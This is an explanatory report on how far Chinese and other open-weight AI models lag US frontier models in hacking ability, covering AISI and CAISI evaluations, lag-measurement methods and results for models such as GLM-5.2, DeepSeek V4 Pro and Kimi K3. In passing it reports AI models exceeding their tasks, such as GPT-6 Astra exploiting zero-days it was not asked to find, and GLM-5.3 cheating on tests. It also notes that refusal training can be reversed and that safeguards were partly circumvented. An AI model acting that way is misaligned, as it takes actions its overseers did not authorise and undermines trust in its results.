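# How frontier AI cyber capabilities spread to Chinese and other non-US developers

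## Background: the models, the developers and why the delay matters

AI models that write software can also find flaws in it, and during 2026 the best of them became so good at breaking into computer systems that governments issued warnings. The strongest came from two US companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which keep control of the models and limit the most dangerous abilities to vetted customers. Developers in other countries, most of them Chinese, reach similar levels some months later and often publish their models for anyone to download. That delay is roughly how long the operators of banks, hospitals and power grids have to repair their software before attackers can freely use similarly capable tools.

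### What a cyber-capable model does

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and a zero-day is one the software's maker does not yet know about. An exploit is the code or procedure that uses the flaw, for instance to run the attacker's commands on someone else's machine. Finding flaws and writing exploits are different skills, as the research group Epoch AI stressed in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), and an attack needs both.

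*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic staff used a model to find vulnerabilities. They put a program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection, gave the model a paragraph that amounted to a request to find a vulnerability, and let it work without further help. The model reads the code, looks for possible flaws, runs the program to test them, and repeats this until it reports a bug or stops without finding one. Many copies work at once, each on a different file, and a final copy filters out reports that are correct but trivial. In OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, this procedure found a 27-year-old flaw that let an outsider crash a machine remotely. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

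After breaking into one machine, an attacker usually still has to survey the network, work out what is worth taking, and move from machine to machine to reach it (lateral movement). To test whether a model can carry out the whole sequence, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses planted in them. Its best-known range, "The Last Ones", imitates a corporate network of about 20 machines. A complete takeover requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

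Repair draws on the same abilities, because defenders have to find a flaw before they can fix it, and a working exploit is the best proof that the flaw is real and urgent. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train its model for these abilities, which came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. AISI sees the same pattern across developers, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. So a company elsewhere that builds a good enough programming model will probably also have built a hacking tool, even if it didn't intend to.

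### Claude Mythos Preview and the dispute over it

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had no plans to make the model generally available. Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain critical software, for defensive work. It also warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate".

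Mythos Preview improved on earlier models mostly in its ability to write exploits. Anthropic's previous public model, Claude Opus 4.6 of February 2026, had already found about 500 zero-days in open-source software, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), but it could rarely exploit them. Carlini and colleagues report that Opus 4.6, in several hundred attempts, only twice produced a working exploit from a set of flaws it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, the researchers graded the worst crash each model could cause on a five-step scale. Mythos Preview reached the top step, full control of the program's execution, on ten fully patched targets, while Opus 4.6 never got past the third. Anthropic engineers with no security training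 asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) adds that the company was most worried by the model's ability to combine separate pieces into complete chains of attack.

Those figures come from the developer, but an outside evaluation is consistent with them. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level tasks, none of which any model could solve before April 2025. It was also the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step cyber range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had been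 given access.

Goldstein went much further in *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point for AI*, calling the model's ability potentially the most destructive cyberweapon in history and predicting that attempts to contain it would probably fail. He also cited a report that OpenAI was about six months behind. Before the end of the month, OpenAI had GPT-5.5, which scored similarly on AISI's tests. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives 71.4% on expert tasks for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a smaller gap than that between AISI's own two published figures for Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 was also on general sale, as the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) pointed out. Sceptics concluded that if a comparable model was available to everybody and no catastrophe had followed, Anthropic had exaggerated.

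Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills. On exploits, it combined about fifteen benchmarks into a single index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead. Much of the confusion arose because there were two versions of Mythos Preview. Some testers had used an early version, which was close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. AISI's later results, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, support this explanation. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5, and also completed a second range that no earlier model had completed.

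The case for a leap in finding vulnerabilities is weaker. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had just committed up to $100 million of free usage to the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that budget. The security start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw already described is easier than finding it. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer library that several AI tools had reportedly searched before. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in discovery probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and better identifying which flaws matter.

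If that is right, much of the ability to find vulnerabilities had already spread before Anthropic restricted anything, and the restriction mainly held back the ability to write exploits. Holding that back still matters a great deal. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* notes that attackers have historically exploited only 5 or 6% of known vulnerabilities, in part because the work took so much expert time.

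### The US frontier from June to November 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5, for vetted defenders, has its cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5, for everyone else, has filters that detect requests about hacking and pass them to an older, weaker model. Mythos 5 was modestly better than Mythos Preview. Epoch AI cites a test of complete attacks in which Mythos 5 succeeded 36.7% of the time and Mythos Preview 29.2%.

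OpenAI's next large step was GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September with a *Safety overview* (2026). *Path to Astra* (2026) rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, making it the first OpenAI model to reach that level. A model qualifies if it can develop working zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on such a target from a general instruction. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in the JavaScript engine V8. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 recent ones. While working on these, Astra found and used two zero-days it had not been asked to find. OpenAI kept access to the most advanced cyber functions limited.

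Outside testers got different results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but reports no successful attack on fully hardened targets. The most recent result favours OpenAI's reading. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports on AISI's hardest range, a hardened company network with no attack path laid out in advance. GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November, took over the network in all 12 runs at a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 runs that were not cut short by a technical fault, and OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol finished none. However, the network had no security team on duty, and AISI had switched off the models' safeguards.

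Anthropic had released its own successors a week earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement as before, with one model offered at two levels of protection.

### Closed and open weights

That arrangement works only because Anthropic keeps control of the model. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them has the model. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights, and every request passes through an interface where the company can filter it, log it or ban the account. These barriers are imperfect. Anthropic itself reported that AISI had made progress, in a brief test, towards a general method of getting round Fable 5's safeguards. But a company that learns of a weakness can fix it for all users at once, and can withdraw the model if necessary.

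Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on a private machine without the developer's filters or monitoring. The one safeguard that comes with the weights is refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users who hold the weights can often reverse this training easily. AISI's testers hardly needed to, because the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused tasks only occasionally, and when it did, they asked again. A developer also cannot recall a released model, because users can share copies. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced its GLM-5.3 in August, it acknowledged that it cannot control how people modify or use the weights once they are public, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

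Openness also has advantages, which AISI sets out alongside the risks. An organisation can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to its own needs, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face could not use US frontier models to investigate because their safeguards prevented it, so it used Z.ai's open GLM-5.2 instead.

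### The developers outside the United States

Four Chinese companies matter most. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, makes the GLM models. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou, released V4-Pro in the spring of 2026. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes the Kimi series, and Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes Qwen. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model when it was released in June, but was still well behind the strongest closed US models. Developers outside China and the US include Mistral in France, Naver and LG in South Korea, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi.

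### Preparation time, and three events that people confuse

AISI describes the delay as preparation time, the period in which defenders can use the most capable closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. It put the lag of the leading open models it tested in mid-2026 at four to seven months. That is not long for fixing software. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the makers of the affected software had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the model had found. Some defenders also have less time than others, since a hospital without access to the restricted model cannot use it to prepare at all. A lag measured on older models may not hold for newer ones, and AISI warns that its figure does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

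Talk of China "catching up" tends to merge three events that can happen months apart and in a different order.

One way a capability spreads is that another developer matches it. OpenAI came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, but this did not give anyone outside OpenAI its model's weights. A Chinese developer may likewise have such a model working internally well before the public hears of it.

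Another is that a government can use the capability, even if no company in its country has matched it. Just Security recounts that in 2025 Chinese state-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code against about 30 organisations, with a handful of successful intrusions. A state might also use a domestic model that its developer has not yet released.

The day when anyone can download a model of that strength comes later, and may be the date that matters most to a criminal group with no laboratory or state backing. After that day, no safeguard can be relied on. Outsiders can sometimes see the gap between a developer building such a model and publishing its weights. For example, Moonshot had announced Kimi K3 while its weights were still unpublished, and AISI planned to test it once they were out. Tests of published weights can show fairly closely when a capability became openly available,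 but not how much earlier the developer or its government had it.

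## How the lag is measured

The lag is the number of months between the date a leading model reached some level of ability and the date a follower reached it. The dates are easy to look up, but it is harder to establish that two models from different companies, released months apart, are equally good at hacking. AISI looks for the earlier model whose test results come closest to the newer model's, while CAISI puts every model on a single numerical scale.

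AISI measures the lag between open-weight and closed-weight models from any country, while CAISI measures the lag between Chinese and US models. In mid-2026 this made little difference, because the best Chinese models were also the best open-weight models. But a strong Chinese model with unpublished weights would shorten the lag CAISI measures and leave AISI's unchanged.

### Matching each open model to an earlier closed one

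AISI relies mainly on its narrow cyber tasks, which are self-contained problems such as exploiting a flaw in a website, working out what a compiled program does, or breaking weak cryptography. It grades each task by the experience a person would need to solve it. For comparisons over time, it uses 70 of its 96 tasks: 18 for a "technical non-expert" such as a data analyst, 25 for an apprentice with one to three years in security, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts at a task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt. AISI averages the success rates and looks for the closed model with similar results. GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, from February, a lag of four months.

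The two models also scored similarly at each of the four difficulty levels. This makes their matching averages more meaningful, since a model that is better at easy tasks and worse at hard ones can have the same average as another model. However, the hardest level, expert, has only eight tasks, so one task changes the expert score by more than 12 percentage points.

AISI uses the same method on the cyber ranges, but the score is the average number of steps a model completes. Each model attacks "The Last Ones", which has 32 steps, ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025, which put it almost seven months behind. AISI's "four to seven months" therefore combines estimates from two kinds of test and is not a margin of error around one estimate. AISI puts less weight on the ranges, partly because it has few of them and partly because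 a stalled run is hard to interpret. The model may lack the hacking skill for the next step, or it may have lost track of a long plan.

This method is easy to follow and needs no statistical model. But it is coarse, because the answer has to be one of the leading closed models' release dates, and those were weeks or months apart.

### Putting models and tasks on one scale

CAISI borrows from item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. When many students answer many questions, the results reveal both how able each student is and how hard each question is. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model has a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

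p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose capability θ equals a task's difficulty δ succeeds half the time. CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it searches for the values that best reproduce the whole table of successes and failures.

The formula is easier to use in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. These equal e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task and we divide one model's odds by the other's, δ cancels out, and only the difference between the two capabilities remains. A given difference therefore means the same odds ratio on every task, easy or hard. CAISI reports capability in points, like the Elo ratings of chess players, with 400 points standing for a tenfold change in odds:

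odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400).

For its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro in spring 2026, CAISI fitted this model to 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks. The benchmarks covered cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each field counted equally, so cyber made up a fifth of the result.

### From points to months

To convert score differences into a time lag, CAISI plots scores against release dates and fits a straight line through each country's frontier models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) defines these as models that score higher than every earlier model from the same country, starting with OpenAI's o1, the first frontier model to support step-by-step reasoning.

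Suppose the US line is S = a + bt, where t is the date in months and b is the number of points gained per month. The line reached a Chinese model's score s at t₀ = (s − a)/b, and the lag is the time from t₀ to the Chinese model's release, which is the horizontal distance between the model and the line on the chart. The vertical distance is the difference in ability, and it equals b times the lag in months. When US progress speeds up, the same lag therefore means a larger difference in ability.

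### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference gives an odds ratio of 10^(460/400), or about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and DeepSeek's are 1 to 14, which is a success rate of about 7%. The same ratio gives DeepSeek a success rate of 39% on a task that GPT-5.5 solves 90% of the time, and about 88% on one that GPT-5.5 solves 99% of the time, so easy tests make the models look much closer than they are. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, so the ratio could plausibly be between 11 and 18 if the two errors are independent.

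CAISI measured the lag by estimating when US models had reached DeepSeek V4 Pro's level. The closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old at the time, and the trend lines also gave a lag of roughly eight months. If GPT-5's score is near 800 points, the US frontier gained nearly 60 points a month between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, the error in DeepSeek's score changes the lag by only about two weeks. The trend line is less certain because it smooths over jumps. Opus 4.6 scored 999 in February, so more than half of the gain may have come in the last few months before GPT-5.5.

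DeepSeek's result looks worse on cyber alone. CAISI used 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a program to retrieve hidden text. GPT-5.5 solved 71% of them, and CAISI estimated from a subset that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve 32%. On each of the three mathematics contests, the two models scored within three points of each other. The eight-month figure therefore averages mathematics, where DeepSeek had nearly caught up, with cyber, where it was far behind.

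Converting the gap between 71% and 32% into months would require knowing when a US frontier model first scored 32%, so the scores alone don't show that the lag is much more than eight months. (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini also scored 32%, but it was a small, cheap model and never at the frontier.) The lag in general ability is a poor guide to the lag in hacking. In July, CAISI fit a separate scale to cyber benchmarks alone, and GLM-5.2 was four months behind on that scale, compared with six months in general ability.

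In DeepSeek's own figures, however, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which is good evidence that it did not pick tests unfavourable to DeepSeek. Two of the benchmarks were also not public. On one of these, PortBench, in which a model has to rewrite programs in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it was running the model correctly.

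The eight-month lag depends heavily on the choice of tests. On six of the nine benchmarks in CAISI's comparison, DeepSeek came within seven points of GPT-5.5. Most of the difference came from the other three: the hacking challenges, PortBench and a set of abstract puzzles. The formula also assumes that a single number describes a model's ability, so that an odds ratio of 14 holds in every field. DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 do not fit that assumption well, because they are level on one mathematics contest and 39 points apart on hacking.

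Using different benchmarks halves the estimated lag. Epoch AI found that, on its general capability index, the best open models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. It also says the average gap in score was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart. The same gap in score therefore corresponds to about eight months of OpenAI's releases but four months of progress at the closed frontier as a whole.

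Epoch AI estimates that open models lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 matched the level closed frontier models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported the same result in *The Epoch Brief* in October. CAISI found the opposite for GLM-5.2, with a smaller lag in hacking than in general ability. These findings cover different models and dates, and they don't settle whether open models lag more in hacking.

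### How a constant lag can hide a growing gap

Measuring the lag in months is useful to a defender with a deadline, but it is a poor way to measure how much stronger the leading models are. The same number of months amounts to a larger gap in capability when the leading models are improving faster.

AISI tracks the speed with time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. It estimates how long each task in the narrow suite would take a human expert, using measured times for over a third of the tasks and expert judgement for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with 2.5 million tokens per task, that length was 16 minutes.

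If the leaders' time horizon doubles every D months, then a follower L months behind handles tasks shorter by a factor of

2^(L/D).

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put D at roughly eight months and called this an upper bound. In February 2026 AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024. The revision makes a large difference to what a lag means:

| Lag | Ratio if D = 8 months | Ratio if D = 4.7 months |
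|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 10 months | 2.4 | 4.4 |

Even if the lag (L) and the doubling time (D) both stay constant, the gap in hours grows. If the lag equals the doubling time, the leader is always ahead by a factor of two. When the leader can do one-hour tasks, the follower can do half-hour tasks. Three doublings later, the leader can do eight-hour tasks and the follower can do four-hour tasks. If D shrinks while L stays the same, the ratio grows too.

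AISI reported that the lag fell from 6–10 months for most of 2025 to 4–7 months in mid-2026. Whether the difference in ability also fell depends on D, the time it takes task length to double. With the old estimate of D for 2025 and the new one for 2026, the leaders' advantage grew slightly, from a factor of 1.7–2.4 to 1.8–2.8. But the new estimate, 4.7 months, also covers 2025. If it is used for both years, the advantage fell from 2.4–4.4 to 1.8–2.8, and open models gained ground on the leaders. This second reading is better supported because the new estimate is based on more models.

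The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly robust. Leaving out any single model moves it only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI gets a similar 4.2 months for general software tasks using data from METR, a non-profit that developed this kind of measurement. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a study by Lyptus Research, finds a longer doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. It also estimates that the Chinese model GLM-5 is 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. That lag equals one doubling, so GLM-5's time horizon is half that of the closed frontier.

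All of these figures may already understate how fast capabilities are growing. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out after AISI's February estimate and beat it by a wide margin. AISI could not tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend, because its tasks had become too easy. Only six take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a time horizon.

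### Which way the errors run

Testers rarely get the most out of a model, and for open models this probably makes the lag look too long. AISI did not specially tune its set-up for open models and believes that it slightly underestimated them as a result. In an earlier experiment, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the instructions and tools around one leading model, and its success rate on cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the tokens that the original needed. Even a single prompt can affect results. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10% lower on CAISI's mathematics tests without one that Z.ai recommends. The bias in the lag comes from putting unequal effort into open and closed models, since neglecting both equally would hardly affect the matching.

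Token limits greatly affect scores but apparently have little effect on the lag. When Lyptus Research let GPT-5.3 Codex retry its failed tasks with 10 million tokens, the length of task it could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Recent models gain the most from a higher limit, so a low limit could match a new open model with too old a closed model and make the lag look longer than it is. AISI checked this by running its full suite with 50 million tokens per task, and each open model still matched the same closed model as before.

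Tests that give every model the same token limit do not account for differences in price. AISI estimates that a full run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for each one with Opus.

Public benchmarks, by contrast, make the lag look too short. Developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, or publish only flattering results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding, but CAISI measured it well below even the older Opus 4.6 on the unpublished PortBench. Cheating also inflates scores. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on tests by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 broke its instructions. The model's successes in multistage attacks came from a separate evaluation, so the cheating does not by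 itself discredit them.

Benchmarks measure the lag poorly once the best models score close to 100%. Epoch AI found that this had helped to conceal how far Mythos Preview was ahead of GPT-5.5. If several closed models released months apart all score near the maximum, and an open model then does too, testers can't tell which of them it has matched, so their estimates of the lag can differ by months. Harder tests show the gaps more clearly. On ExploitBench, which awards partial credit for each stage of an exploit, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 21%, and CAISI later measured 32% for Moonshot's Kimi K3. But ExploitBench gives the model a known flaw and the patch that fixes it. Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for finding flaws in source code that the best models had not already saturated. The published lags therefore mostly describe the ability to exploit flaws, and the lag in finding them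 may be much shorter.

Release dates stand in for the dates on which developers had a working model. If a US company holds its model back for h₁ months after finishing it and a Chinese company holds its own back for h₂ months, the lag between the finished models is the published lag plus h₁ minus h₂. Long safety testing in the US therefore makes the published lag too short, while a long delay before a Chinese release makes it too long. Outsiders don't know h₁ or h₂ with any confidence. The two versions of Mythos Preview show that the dates are hard to pin down even for a known model.

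The measured lag also depends on which public date is used. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) matches a Chinese model to a US one from June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag is four months to the model's release or five to the release of its weights, which is the relevant date for misuse without safeguards. The lag is shortest on the day an open model comes out, then grows by a month every month until the next open release. An average over the whole year would therefore be longer than the figures testers publish after each launch.

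Unreleased models can distort the comparison on both sides. CAISI's analysis of DeepSeek V4 Pro covered only publicly released models, which excludes restricted ones like Mythos Preview. AISI did use the restricted Mythos 5 for comparison in December, but noted that it was no longer Anthropic's most capable model. A Chinese laboratory may also have a stronger model that it hasn't released. Matching an open model to an earlier one therefore puts a date on the level the open model has reached, but doesn't show how far the strongest models on either side have advanced.

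Testers also switch off many of the safeguards on US models. For its capability tests in July, CAISI disabled the filters around these models but left their trained refusals in place. This is the right way to compare ability, but the results overstate what the public can get from a US company. An attacker blocked by the filters may already find an open model more useful than a closed one that is months ahead.

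AISI's ranges have no active defenders, so every model looks more dangerous on them than it would be on a guarded network. The effect on the lag is unclear. If open models learn to evade detection on the same schedule as other skills, both closed and open models reach a given capability later, but the lag in months stays the same. If closed models are further ahead at this than at other skills, the lag against a well-defended target is longer than the ranges suggest. AISI's newer ranges do not resolve this, because even the hardened network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had no security team actively defending it.

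## What tests of Chinese models have found

At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model was close to its US rivals in mathematics but well behind them in hacking. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released on 6 November, and rated it the most capable model from a Chinese developer. It solved 40% of the tasks on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, while OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 73.5%. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit publicly catalogued flaws in web applications, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%. Claude Opus 4, by then more than five months old, beat the Chinese model on both benchmarks, and OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, beat it on Cybench. In mathematics, Kimi K2 Thinking scored higher than GPT-5 on one of two contests.

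The two hacking benchmarks also showed different rates of improvement among Chinese models. Kimi K2 Thinking scored the same as DeepSeek V3.1, an earlier Chinese model, on Cybench, but 14 points higher on CVE-Bench.

### GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

AISI's July 2026 study put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025. It covered GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which AISI thought might be the strongest open models. GLM-5.2 did clearly better than DeepSeek V4 Pro.

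| Model | Closest match on narrow tasks | Lag | Result on "The Last Ones" | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | Level with Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

The published lag of four to seven months fits GLM-5.2 on both narrow tasks and cyber ranges, but it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro only on narrow tasks. DeepSeek did worse on the 32-step cyber range than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model for hacking, so DeepSeek's lag there must be longer than seven months. AISI saw broadly the same results on its other cyber ranges.

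Both models were further behind on the range than on the narrow tasks. On a range, the model has to keep track of passwords, machines and dead ends through a long attack. According to TechInformed, the attacker in "The Last Ones" starts by surveying the network and breaking into a website, then steals credentials and moves between machines. Later it has to reverse-engineer a program, exploit a command-and-control server, tamper with the system that builds the company's software, and copy out the data. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that completes 16 of the 32 steps has done much less than half the work.

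GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, where it stalled. Opus 4.6 went on to average 16 steps. Because the steps mostly have to be completed in order, a model that gets stuck on one may never reach later steps it could have completed. The average number of steps can therefore make a model with one serious weakness look generally weak.

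### Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The government institutes UK AISI and CAISI tested it together between those dates. They reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that its cyber capabilities were significantly below those of the newest US models but better than those of GLM-5.2.

One test was ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The model receives a known flaw and tries to achieve a series of increasingly serious results. The first are reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. Later ones include reading and writing memory it should not be able to access and taking control of what the program does next. The last is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any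 commands on the target.

Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24% (21% in an earlier measurement). The top US models averaged 76.2%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 earned all its points from partial results and didn't reach the highest level on any of the 41 tasks, while the best US models reached it on an average of 20. A partial exploit may let an attacker crash a browser, but usually doesn't let them take over the machine.

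Failing all 41 tasks rules out a success rate close to the US models' rate of about one half, but the model could still succeed occasionally. If the tasks were all equally hard, a model with a 7% chance on each would fail all 41 about one time in twenty. An attacker can also try the same flaw repeatedly.

Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had reached nearly the same conclusion about Claude Mythos Preview in April. By July, four publicly available closed models had also completed the attack, and the best two did so in six and seven of ten attempts.

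A model can be "significantly below" the US frontier and still trail it by a fairly short time. Kimi K3's 17 steps are close to the average of 16 for Opus 4.6, which came out in February. This comparison gives a lag of a little over five months, in the middle of AISI's range. The gap to the newest models was large because US models had improved so much since February.

There is less evidence for Kimi K3 than for GLM-5.2. Because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, the institutes could run only some of their tests, and CAISI's overall cyber score for Kimi K3 is based on ExploitBench alone. The institutes also tested the US models with their system-level safeguards switched off. The Decoder suggested that those safeguards might explain Kimi K3's weakness, because if Moonshot had trained on Claude's answers, Anthropic's filters would have kept advanced attacks out of the training data.

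### How a model can fail these tests and still find real flaws

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports better results. Irregular ran its own copy of the model on three sets of tests. In Atomic Tasks, a set of bounded technical problems, Kimi K3 solved several challenges involving forging certificates, exploiting browsers and corrupting memory. It was particularly good at adapting public exploit techniques to a restricted environment and at turning partial access into a complete attack.

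CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of multistage attacks, is harder. Every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on it at the end of 2025, and closed models solved their first challenges in early 2026. Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve one in Irregular's tests, roughly half a year after the first closed models did. GLM-5.2 had often surveyed the network or completed an early break-in, but had never solved a whole challenge. The half-year gap compares only the dates of first successes, and solving a single challenge doesn't show that Kimi K3 is as reliable as the closed models.

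Kimi K3 had no verified successes in FrontierCyber, where a model looks for vulnerabilities in real targets without being told what to look for. It made progress, as GLM-5.2 had, but did not prove that any flaw had a security impact. Irregular thinks the remaining gap to the best closed models is less in security knowledge than in staying coherent and recovering from setbacks over a long operation.

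Some people who do security research with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 rate them well above their test scores, including for finding flaws in real software. This is consistent with the tests, because ExploitBench does not measure the ability to find flaws, which had probably spread further than the ability to exploit them. V8 is also an unusually difficult target. Google's engineers and outside researchers have hardened it for years, while much of the world's software has had no such attention.

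The two kinds of evidence also count successes differently. Suppose a model finds a real flaw in one of every 50 programs it examines. With one try per program, it would score 2% on a benchmark. A researcher who ran it on a thousand programs would report about 20 real flaws and leave out the other 980 programs. The researcher would also have chosen promising targets, thrown out false alarms and restarted the model when it got stuck. The institutes' tests don't give the model that help. They also limit it to a fixed number of tokens, which puts models that reason at length at a disadvantage.

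In July, Kimi K3 could already be useful to a skilled attacker, who can supply the judgement it lacks. Its failures on ExploitBench and FrontierCyber matter more for people without those skills, who need the model to do the whole job.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro against Claude Mythos 5

Three months later Moonshot released a much stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI reported on 8 December that it performed comparably to Claude Mythos 5 on three new ranges, all better protected than "The Last Ones". Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach that level.

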